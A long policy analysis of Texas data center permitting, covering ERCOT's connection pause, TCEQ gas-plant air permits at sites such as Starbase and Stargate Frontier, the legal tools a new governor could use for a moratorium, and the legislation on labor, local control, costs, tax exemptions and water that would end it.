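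### Where the grid approvals stand

ERCOT's August pause applies to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more and lasts until the eligibility verification is complete. It immediately held up 17 projects that had finished every ERCOT step except getting permission to switch on before the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years.

Smaller data centers were exempt, and so were large users of other kinds, such as factories. The financial information company Octus overstated the pause in August when it wrote that every project in the pipeline would remain on hold until the December reports and meeting. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reported more precisely that no large data center would get approval to come online until after the midterm elections.

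The planning work behind the pause has continued. On 20 August the PUC allowed ERCOT to delay its decisions on who qualified for Batch Zero, and ERCOT sent utilities provisional decisions around the start of September. According to the law firm Baker Botts, these decisions affect a project's place in the queue, how many megawatts it can have and when, and how much financial security it must post.

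ERCOT's *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) warned that a project could still lose its provisional place by failing the verification or by not correcting its technical data. The technical data was an obstacle, as ERCOT had reviewed 290 computer models of how projects would behave on the grid by 20 August and found only about 18 percent acceptable at first review.

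If the verification ends on schedule, ERCOT could start letting some of the 17 projects switch on in the month between the PUC's meeting and Hinojosa's inauguration. Most Batch Zero projects will have to wait longer. ERCOT has until 9 April 2027, almost three months after Hinojosa takes office, to tell them the results of the study. In August it said it did not yet know whether the audit would delay that deadline.

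### SpaceX's permit at Starbase

One of TCEQ's first approvals after the pause was an air permit for a gas plant to power the $24 billion data center that SpaceX wants to build at Starbase. The permit allows 35 temporary gas turbines totaling about 750 MW, which eight permanent turbines would eventually replace.

SpaceX's application put the plant near the Port of Brownsville and listed an industry code for data processing, according to The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026). The application also capped the plant's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at 1.14 tons below the threshold for a federal permit. Companies often accept such caps to avoid a longer federal review. Because the margin is so small, the cap protects neighbors only if someone checks that the turbines run as SpaceX said they would.

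SpaceX was installing the temporary turbines before TCEQ issued the permit, according to satellite images described in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas writes for Cleanview, which tracks power projects and checks the state's air permit database every day. SpaceX may have expected the pause to end soon or thought that a delay would cost more than any penalty.

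The turbines would supply only part of the power SpaceX plans for the site. On 1 December, EconoTimes' *SpaceX Permit Details Planned 4.3-Gigawatt Bloom Energy Fuel-Cell Installation in Texas* (2026) reported plans for about 4.3 GW of fuel cells there, nearly six times the capacity of the 35 turbines. The site's computers would help train an AI model for a network of data centers in orbit. SpaceX may not have every approval it needs for the fuel cells, so a halt in January could still limit the size of the campus.

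### Other permits since the pause

By 18 November, within days of resuming permits, TCEQ had approved 2.9 GW of gas plants at data center sites, according to Cleanview. Starbase accounted for about a quarter of that. Cleanview found another 38 applications pending and estimated, from their progress and TCEQ's usual speed, that the agency could approve 6 to 10 GW more before Hinojosa takes office.

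Much of that estimate came true the next day, 19 November, when TCEQ issued the bigger permit for OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus. It allows 620 gas engines with 2.6 GW of capacity and replaces the earlier permit for 709 MW. That brought the permitted capacity TCEQ had added in less than a week to about 4.8 GW, after subtracting the old permit.

TCEQ issued the Frontier permit almost four weeks before 15 December, the date it had projected in August, despite a pause of nearly two months. The permit may have been nearly ready when the pause ended, which would explain the early date without a rush. TCEQ had made a preliminary decision on the application by 18 September, three days before Abbott's order, and his office had said that staff could keep processing applications during the pause.

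Most developers are not waiting on an air permit to build. Thomas counted 24 GW of data center gas plants with permits in Texas, including the 2.9 GW approved that week. For comparison, the state's operating gas plants total about 84 GW. But only about 3 GW of the permitted plants were operating or under construction, and the other 21 GW were waiting for a developer or customer to go ahead. Another few gigawatts of permits will matter less if those plants also wait.

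They matter much more to the campus that Nexus Data Centers is already building for Anthropic about an hour south of Dallas. The plan calls for a 1.6 GW on-site gas plant and no utility connection. Nexus has an air permit for 24 engines with about 490 MW of capacity, less than a third of the planned total. Its application for up to 5.2 GW of turbines is still pending, and Thomas saw no way for TCEQ to approve it in time. Google has guaranteed Anthropic's lease and power payments, which helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan, so a long halt could affect several companies besides Nexus.

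### What a permit issued before 19 January secures

A developer with an air permit can build the gas plant and run it within the permit's limits without asking TCEQ to approve it again. Stormwater coverage lets the developer clear the land. A halt only on new permits would not affect either authorization. Whether Hinojosa could withdraw a permit that TCEQ has already issued depends on the governor's legal powers.

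An off-grid campus benefits most from this because, once it has an air permit for all the power it needs, it doesn't have to wait for a decision from ERCOT. It still needs water, equipment, financing and a customer, and it may want a tax abatement, but a state halt on approvals could do little to stop it. Stargate Frontier is now much closer to this position than the Nexus campus, whose permit would cover the power for less than a third of its planned capacity.

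The 500 MW campus that depends on the grid would have gained much less. Its TCEQ permits would let the developer put up buildings and install backup generators. But the campus would still have to pass ERCOT's verification, the developer would have to find out in April how much power it could have and when, and the campus would need approval to switch on. The broader halt that Hinojosa promised in October would block those steps.

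Starting construction early may help a developer as much as getting a permit. EconoTimes' *Nomura Sees Greater Permitting Risk for Data Center Projects Planned for 2028* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Hinojosa's moratorium would exempt projects under construction, though her known public statements don't confirm this. If the report is right, SpaceX could claim an exemption based on the turbines it has already installed, while the owner of a permitted plant might not get one if construction hasn't started. Developers would then have a reason to start building before 19 January, even on projects that aren't ready.

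### TD Cowen's warning about a deal

Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen thought "Abbott's lame-duck-permitting push" would make a near-term deal between Hinojosa and developers less likely. They expected Democrats to press her harder to take a firm stand.

Her own statements since the election don't show that happening. On Fox News, for instance, she said she looked forward to working with Elon Musk as long as it benefited Texans. Her media team did not immediately respond when the Tribune asked about the resumed permits on 17 November. But TD Cowen's forecast was about pressure from other Democrats, and we can't tell from her friendly tone in interviews how much of that she faces.

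The permits issued since the election make it harder for Hinojosa to compromise by letting permitted projects finish. When CoreWeave asked her to do so on 7 November, the request covered decisions that Texas had made before or during the campaign. The same promise today would also protect Starbase and several gigawatts of gas plants that TCEQ approved after the election. Democrats who wanted a halt could fairly see that as letting Abbott decide how much the halt would cover.

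Developers that now have their permits have less reason to bargain than those still waiting, such as Nexus, or those with grid projects that need ERCOT's approval. TD Cowen is probably right that a quick industry-wide agreement has become less likely. However, Hinojosa has said the moratorium would end when lawmakers pass protections, so a deal with developers could at most have exempted some projects until then.

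## What Hinojosa can order from 19 January 2027

No Texas statute gives a governor the power to declare a moratorium on data centers. Hinojosa would have to impose one through powers meant for other purposes, and she has not made clear publicly which ones she would use.

The Texas Constitution's *Article 4. Executive Department* makes the governor the state's "Chief Executive Officer" but has voters elect most other executive officers separately. Texas Legal Guide's *Article IV, Section 1 of the Texas Constitution* explains that these officers, including the governor, have only the powers that the constitution or the Legislature gives them.

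At a state Senate hearing in July, the comptroller's office disclosed that 138 facilities had the sales tax exemption. It had certified 59 data centers in 2026, and it said the statute gave it no authority to decline. That answer suggests Abbott could not have stopped data centers that day, though Gina for Texas' *Texas Senate Hearing Reveals Abbott’s Power to Defend Data Center Madness* (2026) presented the hearing as proof that he could. An official required by statute to approve something must keep approving it until lawmakers change the statute, and the comptroller is elected by the voters and doesn't take orders from the governor.

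### A letter to the agencies

The quickest option is to issue directives by letter, as Abbott did. Mesa notes that Hinojosa can rescind or replace his directives on her first day. One letter could tell the PUC and ERCOT to approve no more data center connections until new laws pass, and another could tell TCEQ to issue no more data center permits until then. Together, the letters would cover projects on and off the grid. They would not bind cities or counties, or stop construction that already has its permits.

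The best argument that this would work is that it worked for Abbott. ERCOT stopped Batch Zero on the day of his August letter, and TCEQ held back air permits for nearly two months after his September one. There is also a constitutional argument. Article IV, section 10 says the governor "shall cause the laws to be faithfully executed", and Ron Beal, a law professor at Baylor University, argued in 2010 that the constitution's wording already lets governors direct agencies by executive order. He thought public orders would make governors more accountable for what agencies do. Texas Legal Guide's *Article IV, Section 10 of the Texas Constitution* calls Beal's article persuasive and quotes an 1859 decision of the Texas Supreme Court. The court thought the governor was evidently meant to direct every branch of the executive department, since otherwise he would have "very little to do".

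The best objection is that a letter can't override a statute. Under the Texas Clean Air Act, TCEQ "shall grant" a permit within a reasonable time to an applicant who meets the act's requirements. Senate Bill 6 requires the PUC to write connection standards that support business development as well as protect the grid. Any duty the governor has to see that the laws are faithfully executed covers these laws too. The 1859 passage is also weaker than it looks, since it was an aside in a railroad case, written 17 years before Texas adopted its present constitution.

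In 2005 Governor Rick Perry ordered the state to speed up permit hearings for new coal plants. In February 2007 Stephen Yelenosky, a district judge in Travis County, ruled that Perry had no authority to do so. Hinojosa would be slowing permits down instead, but the dispute would again be over whether a governor can tell agencies how to handle applications. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling because it came from a trial court.

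No court ruled on Abbott's letters before the permit pause ended, so the agencies' compliance is weak evidence that the letters were lawful. In ERCOT's case, Abbott's letter added political pressure, but the grid operator still needed a PUC vote to depart from the commission's rules, which slightly supports the argument that the letters had no legal force of their own.

Hinojosa would need the same cooperation from commissioners Abbott appointed. If they refused, she would have no obvious way to enforce a letter. She has already had to make such a request. After the election, she asked the Texas Parks and Wildlife Commission to postpone a vote on transferring part of a state park to SpaceX, according to *Texas Democrats Hold Sweeping Appointment Power Over Business Courts And Regulators* (Scott, 2026).

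The legal case against her looks stronger, but agencies would probably go along with her in her first few weeks, because they tend to avoid an open fight with a new governor and lawsuits take time. A letter asking for a few months to study ERCOT's audit reports would be easier to defend than one stopping permits indefinitely, since TCEQ could argue that a short delay with a stated reason is still a "reasonable time". The moratorium she promised has no fixed end, which makes that argument harder.

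### A disaster declaration

In July, Hinojosa said Abbott had the "sole unique authority to issue an emergency executive order", according to Courier Texas' *Texas Democrats call for more data center accountability*. The closest power to this is in the Texas Disaster Act of 1975 (*Chapter 418. Emergency Management* of the Texas Government Code). Orders under the act "have the force and effect of law", so they can do much more than a letter.

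To use the act, Hinojosa would first have to find that a disaster had occurred or was imminent. Her declaration would have to describe the disaster, the conditions behind it and the area under threat. The act defines a disaster as severe or widespread harm to people or property, actual or imminent, from any natural or man-made cause, such as drought, extreme heat, air contamination or water contamination. One of the act's stated purposes also helps her, because it mentions disasters caused or made worse by inadequate planning and regulation of private facilities and land use.

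The act covers an "energy emergency", but it limits that term to temporary shortages of petroleum, natural gas or liquid fuel, not electricity. Hinojosa could still argue that data centers threaten a blackout severe enough to meet the general definition of a disaster, but she would struggle to show that the threat is "imminent". The grid met record demand in July, and most of the data centers in the queue don't exist yet and might not need power until 2029 or 2030.

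Drought is the stronger basis for an order, and a drought declaration can last for years. According to Counsel Stack's *Declaration of State of Disaster* (2026), a state of disaster currently ends after 30 days unless the governor renews it. Abbott first declared a drought disaster on 8 July 2022, and the Texas Register was still publishing a renewal in January 2026, which makes about 40 renewals at one every 30 days. But Abbott's *Proclamation 41-4248* declared the disaster only in named counties. A similar order would leave out data centers in wetter parts of the state, and a developer with closed-loop cooling could fairly ask what its project had to do with the drought.

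If the declaration held up, Hinojosa would gain several powers:

- She would command state agencies "having emergency responsibilities", which plausibly include the PUC and TCEQ.
- She could suspend agency rules, and statutes that set procedures for state business, where following them would hinder the response to the disaster.
- She could control who enters a disaster area and who occupies premises there.

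The second power would help most with permits. Automatic stormwater approvals undercut Abbott's pause in October, and a governor could suspend the rules behind them. She probably could not also suspend TCEQ's duty to grant an air permit to a qualified applicant, because that duty is more than a procedure. The state constitution lets only the Legislature suspend laws (Article I, section 28), so a court would have reason to read the governor's exception narrowly.

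The third could conceivably stop construction, though lawmakers seem to have written it with evacuations in mind. Another section lets the governor limit sales of alcohol, explosives and combustibles. A developer could argue from this that the Legislature names an industry when it wants to let a governor restrict it.

The best-known rulings on the act favored Abbott. In 2020 the Texas Supreme Court let him limit each county to one drop-off site for mail ballots during the pandemic, and in *Abbott v. Harris County* (2023) it upheld his ban on local mask mandates. These decisions suggest that a disaster order, unlike a letter, could bind cities and counties, which would bring Hinojosa closer to the halt on "all data center approvals" that she promised in October. But nobody in those cases doubted that COVID-19 was a disaster. Whether an industry's expected growth is a disaster would be in dispute,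 and judges who gave Abbott broad powers in a pandemic may be less willing to give them to Hinojosa for a moratorium.

The act also allows a milder "limited purpose" declaration, which gives the governor only the power to suspend procedures and rules and to waive deadlines for local governments. It would look less like a seizure of power, but Hinojosa would still have to show that there was a disaster.

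The 30-day limit would inconvenience Hinojosa more than restrict her, because she could renew the declaration. A declaration made on 19 January would need seven renewals to last until 1 September 2027, when new laws would generally take effect. The Legislature can end a state of disaster at any time, but only "by law", which ordinarily means passing a bill that Hinojosa could veto.

### Naming chairs and filling seats

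Hinojosa's power over the agencies will grow slowly. She can name the chairs of the PUC and TCEQ as soon as she takes office, but she would have to choose from the sitting commissioners unless there was a vacancy. A chair runs the meetings and has considerable influence over what comes up for a vote, but casts only one vote. The PUC's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, could lose that title and stay on the commission.

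TCEQ has three full-time commissioners with six-year terms, according to the encyclopedia entry *Texas Commission on Environmental Quality*. The PUC has five, also with six-year terms. Some terms on each commission end every odd-numbered year, at the end of August for TCEQ and on 1 September for the PUC, so one TCEQ seat and at most two PUC seats should come up in 2027. Unless someone leaves early, Abbott's appointees will still have a majority on both commissions that autumn.

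Guajardo (2026) reported in *What the Texas blue wave could mean* that Hinojosa could appoint at least two TCEQ commissioners. That matches the ordinary schedule for a four-year governor, who fills one seat in 2027 and another in 2029. The two appointments could give her a majority, but possibly not until more than halfway through her term, long after she wants the moratorium to end.

Hinojosa can't speed this up by firing commissioners. Under Article XV, section 9 of the Texas constitution, a governor can remove an appointee with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but only "the governor who appoints" an officer has that power, so she could remove her own appointees but not Abbott's. State law lists other grounds for removing commissioners, such as losing a required qualification, but disagreeing with the governor is not one of them.

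Commissioners sometimes resign under pressure when the law can't force them out. After the 2021 winter storm, all three PUC commissioners resigned within weeks, the last of them at Abbott's request. But Abbott had appointed them, and they had just presided over a deadly blackout. TCEQ's commissioners have less reason to resign for a governor from the other party, although Public Citizen has already called on them to do so.

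Any replacement needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, according to Texas Legal Guide's *Article IV, Section 12 of the Texas Constitution*. With all 31 there, a nominee would need 21 votes, and any 11 senators could block one. The 2027 vacancies may help Hinojosa because both dates fall after the regular session is due to end. Governors can make appointments while the Senate is in recess, and those appointees usually start work before senators vote on them.

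One part of the same section could give Hinojosa an earlier chance to nominate a commissioner. After a recess appointment, the governor must nominate the appointee "or some other person" in the first ten days of the Senate's next session. The tenth day of this session is 21 January, two days after Hinojosa takes office. If Abbott appointed a commissioner after the Senate last met and didn't submit the nomination before leaving, she could nominate someone else. Abbott can prevent this by submitting his nominations in the session's first week, and he has good reason to.

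TCEQ's executive director, whom the commissioners appoint and oversee, issues many uncontested permits. In October, the agency had an interim director, Steven Schar. If the post is still open in January, the choice of a permanent director could affect data center permits sooner than a new commissioner would, but Abbott's appointees would make that choice.

### Calling a special session

Only a governor can call a special session, as Hinojosa said in July, but the power is less useful to her than it was to Abbott because lawmakers will already be meeting when she takes office. She can instead declare data center bills an emergency, which lets both chambers vote on them in the first 60 days of the regular session.

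If the regular session ended without the laws she wants, Hinojosa could call special sessions. The constitution limits each one to 30 days and to subjects the governor chooses, but it doesn't limit how many she can call, so she could keep lawmakers in Austin through the summer with only data centers on the agenda. She couldn't make them pass anything, and approvals would continue during the sessions unless some other order had stopped them.

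Lawmakers could also pass a short bill that imposed a moratorium or gave the governor the power to impose one. Developers could still challenge the law on constitutional grounds, but they could no longer argue that the governor had acted without the Legislature's authority, which is the weakness in all her other options.

### Can she revoke permits that Texas has already issued?

TCEQ can revoke or suspend a permit, but state law generally requires a reason, such as a violation of the permit's terms or false information in the application. A new governor's opposition to data centers would not be enough. The permit holder is also entitled to notice and a chance to respond. The air permits for Starbase and Stargate Frontier are therefore fairly safe. Starbase's may be at greater risk because SpaceX was installing turbines there before it had the permit, though Texas more often fines companies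 for that sort of violation than revokes their permits.

TCEQ suspended 17 stormwater authorizations in October without a long proceeding, which is an awkward precedent for developers. But the agency could say it was correcting a mistake, because software had granted those authorizations while a pause was supposedly in force. It would be harder to say that about an air permit that its engineers had reviewed.

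Some permits that can't be revoked may still expire. Under TCEQ's rules, an air permit ordinarily lapses if the holder doesn't begin construction within 18 months, although the holder can ask for an extension. A developer that got a permit in November 2026 would have until May 2028 to start. Many of the 21 GW of permitted gas plants that aren't yet under construction have no customer, and some of their owners may need an extension. A commission with Hinojosa's appointees could be stricter about granting them.

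### Who could sue

A developer still waiting for a decision on a complete application would probably have the strongest legal case. Under the Texas Water Code, people affected by TCEQ's failure to act with reasonable promptness can ask a court to make the agency explain the delay, and the court can order it to act. Nexus, which is building for Anthropic and still needs an air permit for most of its planned power, could be in that position. If Nexus won, TCEQ would have to make a decision but could still refuse the permit on proper grounds.

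Developers could also sue officials for acting beyond their legal authority. Texas courts can order an official to stop, but they generally don't award damages. A suit over grid connections would be harder. In a 2023 case involving San Antonio's city-owned utility, the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT shares the state's immunity from lawsuits and that complaints of that kind go to the PUC. A developer would therefore have to start with the PUC, which would already have agreed to the halt.

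A developer claiming that the moratorium had taken its property would face an unfavorable precedent. In 2002 the US Supreme Court decided that moratoriums totaling 32 months around Lake Tahoe did not automatically require the government to compensate landowners. A halt of eight months would be a quarter as long. A developer whose permit Texas had revoked would have a better claim, particularly if it had already spent money relying on the permit.

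Jones Day told clients in August that neither Texas's pause nor New York's moratorium stopped companies from challenging the restrictions in court. Companies had less reason to challenge Abbott's pauses because they were supposed to end with the audits, and a developer may not want to sue an agency whose approval it will need again. A halt that depends on the Legislature could last far longer, which gives companies more reason to sue. The largest operators might still leave the lawsuits to smaller companies, since a shortage of approved sites makes the ones they already have more valuable.

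If a moratorium were challenged in court, the attorney general would normally defend the state agencies involved. Scott reports that Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson is a Democrat, like Hinojosa. Democrats also won all three contested seats on the Fifteenth Court of Appeals, which hears appeals from the state's business courts and most appeals in civil suits against the state. It could well be the first appeals court to consider a moratorium, although the Texas Supreme Court would make the final decision.

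People who oppose a data center can also sue. A neighbor could challenge an air permit by arguing that TCEQ didn't follow the law in issuing it. The deadline to sue is ordinarily 30 days, so it will have passed for most of November's permits before Hinojosa takes office.

### How New York did it

Governor Kathy Hochul imposed New York's July moratorium, which Jones Day calls the first statewide one, through Executive Order No. 62. Abbott instead wrote letters to agency heads and, as Kearney and Crooks point out, never issued a formal moratorium. Hinojosa has promised one, so she may prefer to issue an executive order, as Hochul did.

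Numbering and titling Hinojosa's order would make it easier to find and harder to reinterpret than Abbott's letters, whose scope was in dispute for weeks, but wouldn't give her any more power. The New York order is a better model for writing a moratorium than for enforcing one in Texas. New York's environmental commissioner serves at the governor's pleasure, so Hochul can replace one who won't carry out an order. In Texas, the equivalent decisions belong to three commissioners whom Hinojosa didn't choose and can't dismiss.

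## The laws the halt would wait for

Hinojosa hasn't said which laws would end the moratorium, but her six priorities from July are the best guide to what she would accept. Republicans already agree with some of them. By late November, 23 of the 31 state senators backed a repeal of the sales tax exemption. But it is not obvious how a requirement to use union labor would pass a Republican Senate.

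### Union and licensed labor

Gina Hinojosa's campaign asked lawmakers to make operators hire "skilled, licensed, union labor" and to undo "fast-track rollbacks" of safety rules. Licensing is the easier part to legislate because Texas already licenses electricians. Lawmakers could close any exceptions that let data center builders use unlicensed electricians, and pay for inspectors to check.

A union requirement would be much harder. The state's right-to-work law bars employers from requiring union membership, and federal labor law limits how far a state can push private companies to deal with unions. Lawmakers could try attaching labor standards to a tax break, but Hinojosa also wants to end the tax breaks, which would remove that incentive to comply.

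Her argument is about safety. She told reporters that builders short of workers were using unlicensed electricians and that "people will die", according to the San Antonio Current. Her campaign's July release makes the same point but gives no accident figures, so the size of the problem is unclear. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers and the Texas AFL-CIO, which usually side with Democrats, support data center projects because the jobs pay well. They may dislike a long halt even if they like her labor rules.

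The industry responds to labor concerns mainly by citing the number of jobs. The accounting firm PwC estimated in a report for the Data Center Coalition that the industry supported 364,000 Texas jobs in 2023, according to the Star-Telegram's *An era of unregulated data centers*. The San Marcos Record reported that the coalition put direct jobs that year at 61,060, which is about one-sixth of the total. An economic model estimated the rest, which are jobs at suppliers and at businesses where data center and supplier workers spend their wages. Such models don't normally account for what the workers would have done if the data centers had gone elsewhere. At the July hearing on the sales tax exemption, the comptroller's office rejected the idea that data centers are major job creators, according to Gina for Texas.

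Senate Republicans might accept a licensing rule, which they could justify as a safety measure, but a union mandate would mean abandoning a right-to-work policy that their party has defended for decades.

### A local say in where data centers go

Hinojosa wants Texans to decide "if and how" data centers come to their communities. Laws to that effect would let counties refuse a project or set conditions on it.

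Public Citizen has proposed a detailed version of the first. It would let counties set minimum distances between data centers and homes or schools, limit noise at the fence line and restrict the use of drinking water. Counties could also make a developer post a bond to pay for removing the buildings if the company fails. The group counted 31 counties that have passed resolutions asking for more authority, though its list names 32. Caldwell County, south of Austin, passed its resolution two days after Hill County's moratorium and also asked for independent environmental assessments, the Texas Observer reported.

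The difference between the two kinds of law would matter to Laura Crawford, who lives near the proposed Comanche Circle campus southwest of Fort Worth. Crawford told the Star-Telegram that the closest building would be 300 feet from her property line. A 1,000-foot setback would force the developer to move that building but would still allow the campus. A zoning law would let the county reject the whole project.

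Ryan Hughes of Sailfish, the company behind Comanche Circle, opposes county zoning because investors can't commit to years of construction if a county can change the rules partway. He wants one statewide framework. Some Democrats also have doubts about county zoning. Ramón Romero Jr., a state representative from Fort Worth, told the Star-Telegram that counties lack the resources to plan development. He would rather have cities annex the land.

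Republicans disagree about how to regulate data centers. Rural members have sided with Democrats on moratoriums and other limits, while urban and suburban members have tried to restrict local governments, according to E&E News' *Push to regulate Texas data centers crimped by calendar*. In March, activist Rena Schroeder proposed a ban on data centers at a Republican precinct meeting in Falls County. Schroeder left the party after other members insisted on regulations instead, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

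One available compromise comes from David Cook, a Republican who has just won a Senate seat covering Hood and Somervell counties. He has suggested a uniform state process with "some limited local control", perhaps modeled on the permits cities issue for specific land uses. Developers would have to explain their water and power needs at a public hearing. Whether this would satisfy Hinojosa depends on whether the county could reject a project at the end of the process.

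Some counties would vote yes. Officials in Bosque County, northwest of Waco, expect a data center already under construction to bring in $70 million over three decades and raise the county's tax revenue by 120 percent, according to The Texas Tribune.

### A ban on nondisclosure agreements

The third demand would probably be the easiest to meet. A statute could ban local officials from signing nondisclosure agreements with data center developers and make existing ones unenforceable.

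That wouldn't be enough by itself. Texas law lets governments withhold some information about companies they are negotiating with and discuss such deals in closed meetings, so officials could keep a project secret without signing anything. To give residents the warning Hinojosa wants, lawmakers would also have to narrow those exceptions or set a deadline for developers to publish their names, sites, and expected power and water use.

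Hood County shows why residents want the numbers early. Minutes of a water district meeting there recorded how much water a developer had requested for three data centers. The developer later told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the figure was wrong and that all three would use less than 50,000 gallons of groundwater a day. The public had no independent way to tell which figure was right.

Developers have a reasonable case for some secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they learn a technology company is buying. A law could let a developer stay anonymous until it has an option to buy the land. Helen Kerwin, the Republican representative from Glen Rose, asked Abbott in March for "transparency requirements" covering projects that need a lot of water or power. Republicans have also written disclosure rules into a Senate bill on water, though its sponsor's summary includes nothing about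 nondisclosure agreements.

### Proof that households won't pay more

Hinojosa wants companies to prove that households won't pay more for electricity or water, including through the "hidden costs" of grid upgrades, transmission and new power plants. Transmission costs are the easiest of these to trace.

Texas pools the cost of transmission lines across the ERCOT grid. Each local utility pays a share based on how much power its customers use during the 15-minute interval of highest demand in each month from June through September, and passes that cost on to them. A large customer can avoid most of the charge by cutting its use during those four intervals, but households are usually running their air conditioners then.

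Suppose, in round numbers, that the existing lines cost $5 billion a year and customers draw 80 GW during the four intervals. Each kilowatt then costs $62.50 a year, and a household that draws 4 kilowatts pays $250. Connecting the imaginary 500 MW campus requires new lines that cost $1 billion to build, which adds about $100 million a year for depreciation, upkeep, taxes and the utility's return.

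| Case | Campus pays per year | Household pays per year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus draws 500 MW at the peaks | $31.7 million | $253.42 | +$3.42 |
| Campus uses its own generators at the peaks | $0 | $255.00 | +$5.00 |
| Campus draws 500 MW but needs only $200 million of lines | $31.2 million | $249.44 | –$0.56 |
| Campus draws 500 MW and also pays for its own $1 billion of lines | $131.1 million | $248.45 | –$1.55 |

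In this example, the campus lowers household bills if it needs less than about $310 million of new lines, because it helps pay for the existing grid. If it needs more, it raises them. One campus changes the household's bill only slightly, but twenty like the first would add about $61 a year, and twenty like the second would add $100.

The July rules are supposed to move Texas toward the last row by making data centers pay for the lines that serve them. A statute would make that requirement harder for a later commission to undo.

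Wholesale electricity prices are harder to deal with. If data centers raised them by $5 per megawatt-hour, a household using 14 megawatt-hours a year would eventually pay $70 more a year, far more than the amount in any single row of the table. No developer can prove this won't happen, because it depends on how many power plants other companies build. Lawmakers would have to settle for something a company can demonstrate, such as bringing its own generation or paying into a fund that credits households.

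The evidence so far doesn't show that data centers are the main reason Texans' bills have risen. E&E News reported in July that Texas's rising costs had more to do with state-mandated upgrades against severe weather. Nationally, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less since 2019 in states where electricity demand grew faster, because more sales helped cover the grid's fixed costs. But that growth was small compared with what developers have requested in Texas, and demand affects prices differently when a grid is short of power plants than when it has spare capacity.

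Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition says that large data centers often add power to the grid and make it more stable. A Heritage Foundation analyst told The Daily Signal that most of the big AI companies have signed a voluntary White House pledge to pay utilities enough that household rates don't have to rise. A company that intends to keep the pledge should have little objection to a law requiring the same payments.

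Republicans are closest to Hinojosa on this demand, since Abbott's June letter wanted data centers to lower household bills.

### An end to subsidies

The sales tax exemption covers the electricity a data center uses and the equipment it needs, such as cooling systems and emergency generators. Texas's state sales tax is 6.25 percent, so a company that buys $500 million of exempt equipment saves about $31 million. To qualify, a standard data center must invest $200 million over five years and create 20 jobs, while a large one must invest $500 million and create 40 jobs.

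Lawmakers expected the exemption to cost little. Official analyses in 2013 and 2015 projected "no significant fiscal impact", according to *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk* (Warner and Thornton, 2026).

| Fiscal years | State revenue lost |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | $14.6 million (estimate) |
| 2025 | Just over $1 billion |
| 2026–27 | $3.2 billion (projection) |
| 2028–29 | $3.3 billion (projection) |

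The first and last figures come from the Senate's instructions to its finance committee, as the Star-Telegram reported. The other two come from the comptroller's office, which had earlier expected the 2025 cost to be only $130 million, according to EnergyCapital. The Texas Tribune (2026) called the $3.2 billion projection a likely "vast underestimate", and the growth in certified sites supports that view. The comptroller had certified 138 sites by late July, 59 of them in 2026, so the total had grown by about three-quarters in seven months. After that growth, it would be surprising if the cost stayed almost flat through 2029.

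At most 79 sites had the exemption in fiscal 2025, which works out to about $13 million each. If a large data center created only the 40 jobs the law requires, the exemption would come to more than $300,000 per job a year. Many sites presumably employ more people, but the state has done little to check. *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026) reports that auditors had examined 20 of the 138 sites by July and found six out of compliance.

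The industry replies that it pays far more than it saves. PwC estimated that data centers directly and indirectly generated $3.5 billion in state and local taxes in Texas in 2023. According to Houston Press, a newer PwC report put their contribution to the state's economy at $65.8 billion in 2024, up from $52.6 billion the year before. According to a study described in *Texas data centers to generate $5.1B in local tax revenue* (Cobler, 2026), local governments could collect $5.1 billion a year from data centers by 2028, though the companies would keep billions more through tax breaks.

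These figures would justify the exemption only if the data centers would have gone elsewhere without it. Some probably would have, since other states offer similar breaks. Diorio also warns that regulatory uncertainty could send investment out of Texas. But if companies choose Texas mainly for its land and power, most of the tax revenue would come anyway. Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, pointed to the state's land, workforce, relatively cheap electricity and separate grid. The long interconnection queue suggests that Texas no longer needs the exemption to attract applications.

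The hardest question in a repeal is what to do about sites that already have the exemption. The largest can keep it for 20 years, so a law that only stopped new certifications would leave most of the current cost in place for years. Ending it for everyone would save much more, but companies would say they had built in Texas because of the state's promise. Warner and Thornton, of the law firm Holland & Knight, told clients that existing projects were at risk too. So developers have a reason to get certified now, though certification might not protect them.

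Hinojosa has voted for data center tax breaks. The Daily Signal found that she supported a 2017 bill that made it easier to meet the exemption's job requirement, and a 2023 bill to extend the exemption to campuses on separate parcels of land. The 2023 bill passed the House but not the Senate. The exemption cost much less in 2017 than it does now, which may explain why she changed her mind.

Ending the state exemption wouldn't end all subsidies. Counties and cities can reduce property taxes, and a separate state program can cut school taxes for the gas plants that supply data centers. Senate Republicans have proposed limiting local tax abatements to 50 percent of a facility's market value. A campus worth $2 billion could still avoid property tax on $1 billion, so the proposal doesn't meet Hinojosa's demand to stop subsidies.

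### Water contracts that lapse

Hinojosa's last demand would make any water contract with a data center unenforceable if the contract threatens a community's supply. The law would need a clear trigger, such as a reservoir level or a stage in the supplier's drought plan. Otherwise, every cutoff could lead to a lawsuit over whether the supply was threatened.

State law already requires some suppliers to divide the available water proportionally among their customers during a shortage. Hinojosa would have suppliers serve data centers last. A data center that relies on evaporative cooling might have to shut down if its supplier cut it off, so lenders would probably insist on closed loops or a second source of water. Such a law could reduce water use even if no supplier canceled a contract. Applying it to existing contracts would be legally riskier than applying it to new ones.

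It also would not cover developers who drill their own wells, since they have no contract to cancel. Texas landowners can generally pump as much groundwater as they like from under their land, even if a neighbor's well runs dry. Crawford wants lawmakers to reconsider that rule. Changing it would be a much bigger step and would also affect farmers and cities.

Public Citizen cites an estimate that Texas data centers used more than 25 billion gallons of water in 2025. Diorio says they use less than half a percent of the state's supply. The two figures are compatible, since 25 billion gallons is about 77,000 acre-feet and half a percent of Texas's roughly 16 million acre-feet is about 80,000.

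The effect on a small town can be larger than a statewide share suggests. Residents near the Comanche Circle campus have warned that it could use up to 1 million gallons of water a day, The Texas Tribune reported. Tolar, the nearest town, has about 1,300 people. If each uses 130 gallons a day, 1 million gallons would be about six times the town's daily use.

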